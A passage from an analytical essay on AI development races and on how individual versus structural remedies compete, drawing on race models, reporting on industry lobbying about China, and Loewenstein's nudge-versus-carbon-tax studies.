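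Enmity is also not purely structural. Two firms can lower it by agreeing to share profits, which changes what each gets if it loses, or by coming to dislike each other less. The model treats enmity and the perception of danger as separate and fixed, but people who badly want to beat a rival may persuade themselves that doing so is safe.

### How talk of a race can help to create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks both of describing AI development as a race and of an actual race. They recognised that the description partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a limited number of talented researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. But they worried about incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and about a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for ways of describing AI development that might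 encourage people to collaborate.

In the extended race model, if talk of a race raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 between teams that saw nine-tenths of the danger, the risk would rise from 11 to 71 percent, even with no change in any team's technology.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's later advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times,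 sometimes to argue for weaker copyright restrictions on training data.

Companies can benefit from this story through government contracts and lighter regulation, so their incentives affect what officials hear. What officials believe can then affect the incentives of people in China. In the summer of 2025, the US government declared a race for global dominance in the first line of its AI plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is only one person's remark, but it illustrates how the story could become what Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

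An article in Transformer also argues that the story exaggerates China's interest in AGI. China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. However, its current five-year plan says the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build it. Chinese laboratories' lower spending is ambiguous evidence because, according to the article, they have less money and fewer advanced chips, so they might race harder if they could. Much of the article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently confirm his earlier concerns.

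The usual argument for racing is also weaker if rivals respond to each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the earlier example with risks of 20 and 30 percent, hurrying was the better choice if the rival's decision was fixed. But if the rival may copy the laboratory's choice, going slowly is better when the chance of copying is above 73 percent. A laboratory that believes its rival will race regardless may never find out whether restraint would have worked.

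#### When the original fear disappears

A race can continue after people stop holding the belief that started it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that the United States decided to build an atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one, even though people worried about a catastrophe right up to the first test. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test took place in July. By then the United States had spent heavily on the project and was still fighting Japan. Fear of Germany therefore helps to explain why the project began, but not why the test went ahead.

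Competition can also affect what the public knows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes robust public debate about the risks harder. If people then underestimate those risks, a psychologist surveying them would find a real misperception, but better reasoning would not correct it because companies would still be keeping the relevant information secret.

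To test such an account, researchers would have to establish the order of events. If talk of a race changes incentives, hostile descriptions of a rival should become more common before budgets grow or safety rules weaken. If officials use such talk only to justify decisions they have already made, those descriptions should become more common afterwards.

### When one remedy displaces another

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), by the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein, gives the strongest reason to treat psychological and structural accounts as rivals. The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, while the "s-frame" looks at the system in which people act. Chater and Loewenstein had long believed that many social problems could be solved cheaply by helping individuals behave differently. They now think this was a mistake, because such remedies have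 had disappointingly modest results and have distracted researchers and policymakers from changing the system. They also argue that focusing on individuals helps companies that oppose systemic change.

Their argument is partly structural, since it explains the popularity of psychological remedies by who benefits from them. Freudenburg and Pastor had a similar suspicion about agencies that blamed opposition to technology on public irrationality. An equivalent in AI would be a company that promoted lessons in spotting a chatbot's mistakes to discourage a law making the company responsible for those mistakes.

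#### Support for a carbon tax

Loewenstein and two colleagues had earlier tested whether a mild remedy can reduce support for a stronger one. The mild remedy was a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. According to their essay, *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they ran six studies because the economist Richard Thaler had pointed out in 2017 that critics had no evidence that nudges reduce support for stronger remedies.

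In the first four comparisons below, the nudge was a rule requiring large electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The alternative was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax. Others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The table shows how many chose the tax, with or without the nudge:

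| Comparison | Only the tax available | Tax and nudge available |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 70% | 55% |
| Second study, costs of the tax not emphasised | 72% | 63% |
| Second study, costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| Third study, costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| Third study, nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |

Support for the tax fell whenever people could choose the green energy nudge, although neither drop in the second study was statistically significant by itself. The retirement nudge had no such effect, so people were not simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once. They seem to have seen the green energy nudge as an easier solution to the same problem.

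Training in public policy did not prevent this. In another study, the researchers asked 641 graduates of a public policy school about both policies, one after the other. Among those who considered the tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first.

The last study suggests that this effect can be avoided. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. But it was 72 percent among people who considered the nudge first and learned that it would do little to reduce total emissions. This information did not noticeably reduce support for the nudge. Governments may therefore be able to offer both kinds of remedy if they are honest about how little the milder one will achieve.

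The survey participants made hypothetical choices, and none of the studies was about AI. Loewenstein helped to run the studies and to write the later argument against individual remedies, so the two are not independent. The nudge is also only partly a psychological remedy, because it was a rule that the government would impose on electricity companies. The studies show that a cheap remedy can displace a costly one, but they don't quite show that a psychological remedy can displace a structural one.

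Even if remedies compete with each other, worries may not. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe mostly left concern about present harms unchanged. People may be able to worry about two dangers yet feel that one policy is enough for each.

#### Replies to Chater and Loewenstein

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 33 commentaries and a response from Chater and Loewenstein. One commentary agreed that behavioural scientists had diverted attention from the rules and institutions that affect people's decisions, and added that economists would have to rethink what they mean by preferences and incentives. This would bring psychology back into the structural account, because a tax or a fine works only if people respond to it as its designers expect.

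In a separate reply, *The I-frame vs. S-frame*, Andreas and Jabakhanji (2023) blame neoliberalism, a political outlook that favours markets and individual responsibility. If they are right, researchers may have turned to individual remedies partly because the political climate favoured such remedies, and not only because they misjudged how well those would work. The same climate could limit what a better-informed researcher can change.

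### Public support for structural remedies

Structural remedies depend on psychology too, because voters and politicians have to accept them. A remedy that would work can still fail because of how people picture its costs. In the second carbon-tax study, emphasising that the tax would raise the cost of heating, transport and other goods reduced support from 72 to 46 percent when the nudge was not available, a larger drop than any caused by the nudge. In the final study, when the nudge came first, support for the tax was 13 points higher among people who learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes.

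People may also underestimate how much a structural remedy would achieve. Participants in the first study rated the nudge and the tax as about equally effective, although the researchers say the tax would reduce emissions substantially more. The policy graduates thought the nudge was slightly more effective. A tax works through millions of small, unseen decisions, which are harder to picture than a household switching to clean electricity.

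The causes of AI risk can be just as hard to picture. A market that rewards haste can't be filmed the way a driver looking at a phone can. American history offers a rough parallel. In the nineteenth century, Congress regulated railways without understanding how to build them, because customers could see that they were paying unfair prices. The harm from complex financial derivatives was harder to see before 2008, and lawmakers largely left the industry unregulated. Lobbying could also explain the difference, so the comparison does not show that visibility was decisive.

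Competition gives companies and officials an argument against the laws that would limit it. In 2024, according to Transformer, a campaign website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI." A voter who believed this might oppose the bill even if they wanted companies to be more careful.

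Fear alone may not produce support either. According to a theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, frightening messages lead people to act only if they also think the proposed response will work. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject. A campaign that explains how competition traps everyone could therefore discourage people unless it also shows them a way out.

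Some structural remedies can help create the beliefs they depend on. Jervis points out that inspections cannot guarantee that a rival will stay peaceful, but they make cooperation easier by relieving immediate fears and giving warning of new dangers. Splitting a large agreement into small steps helps in a similar way, because each side can check whether the other kept its promise before taking the next step, and loses little if the other broke it. Two AI companies that distrust each other could start with a week's pause. If one cheated, the other would lose less than it would in a year's pause.
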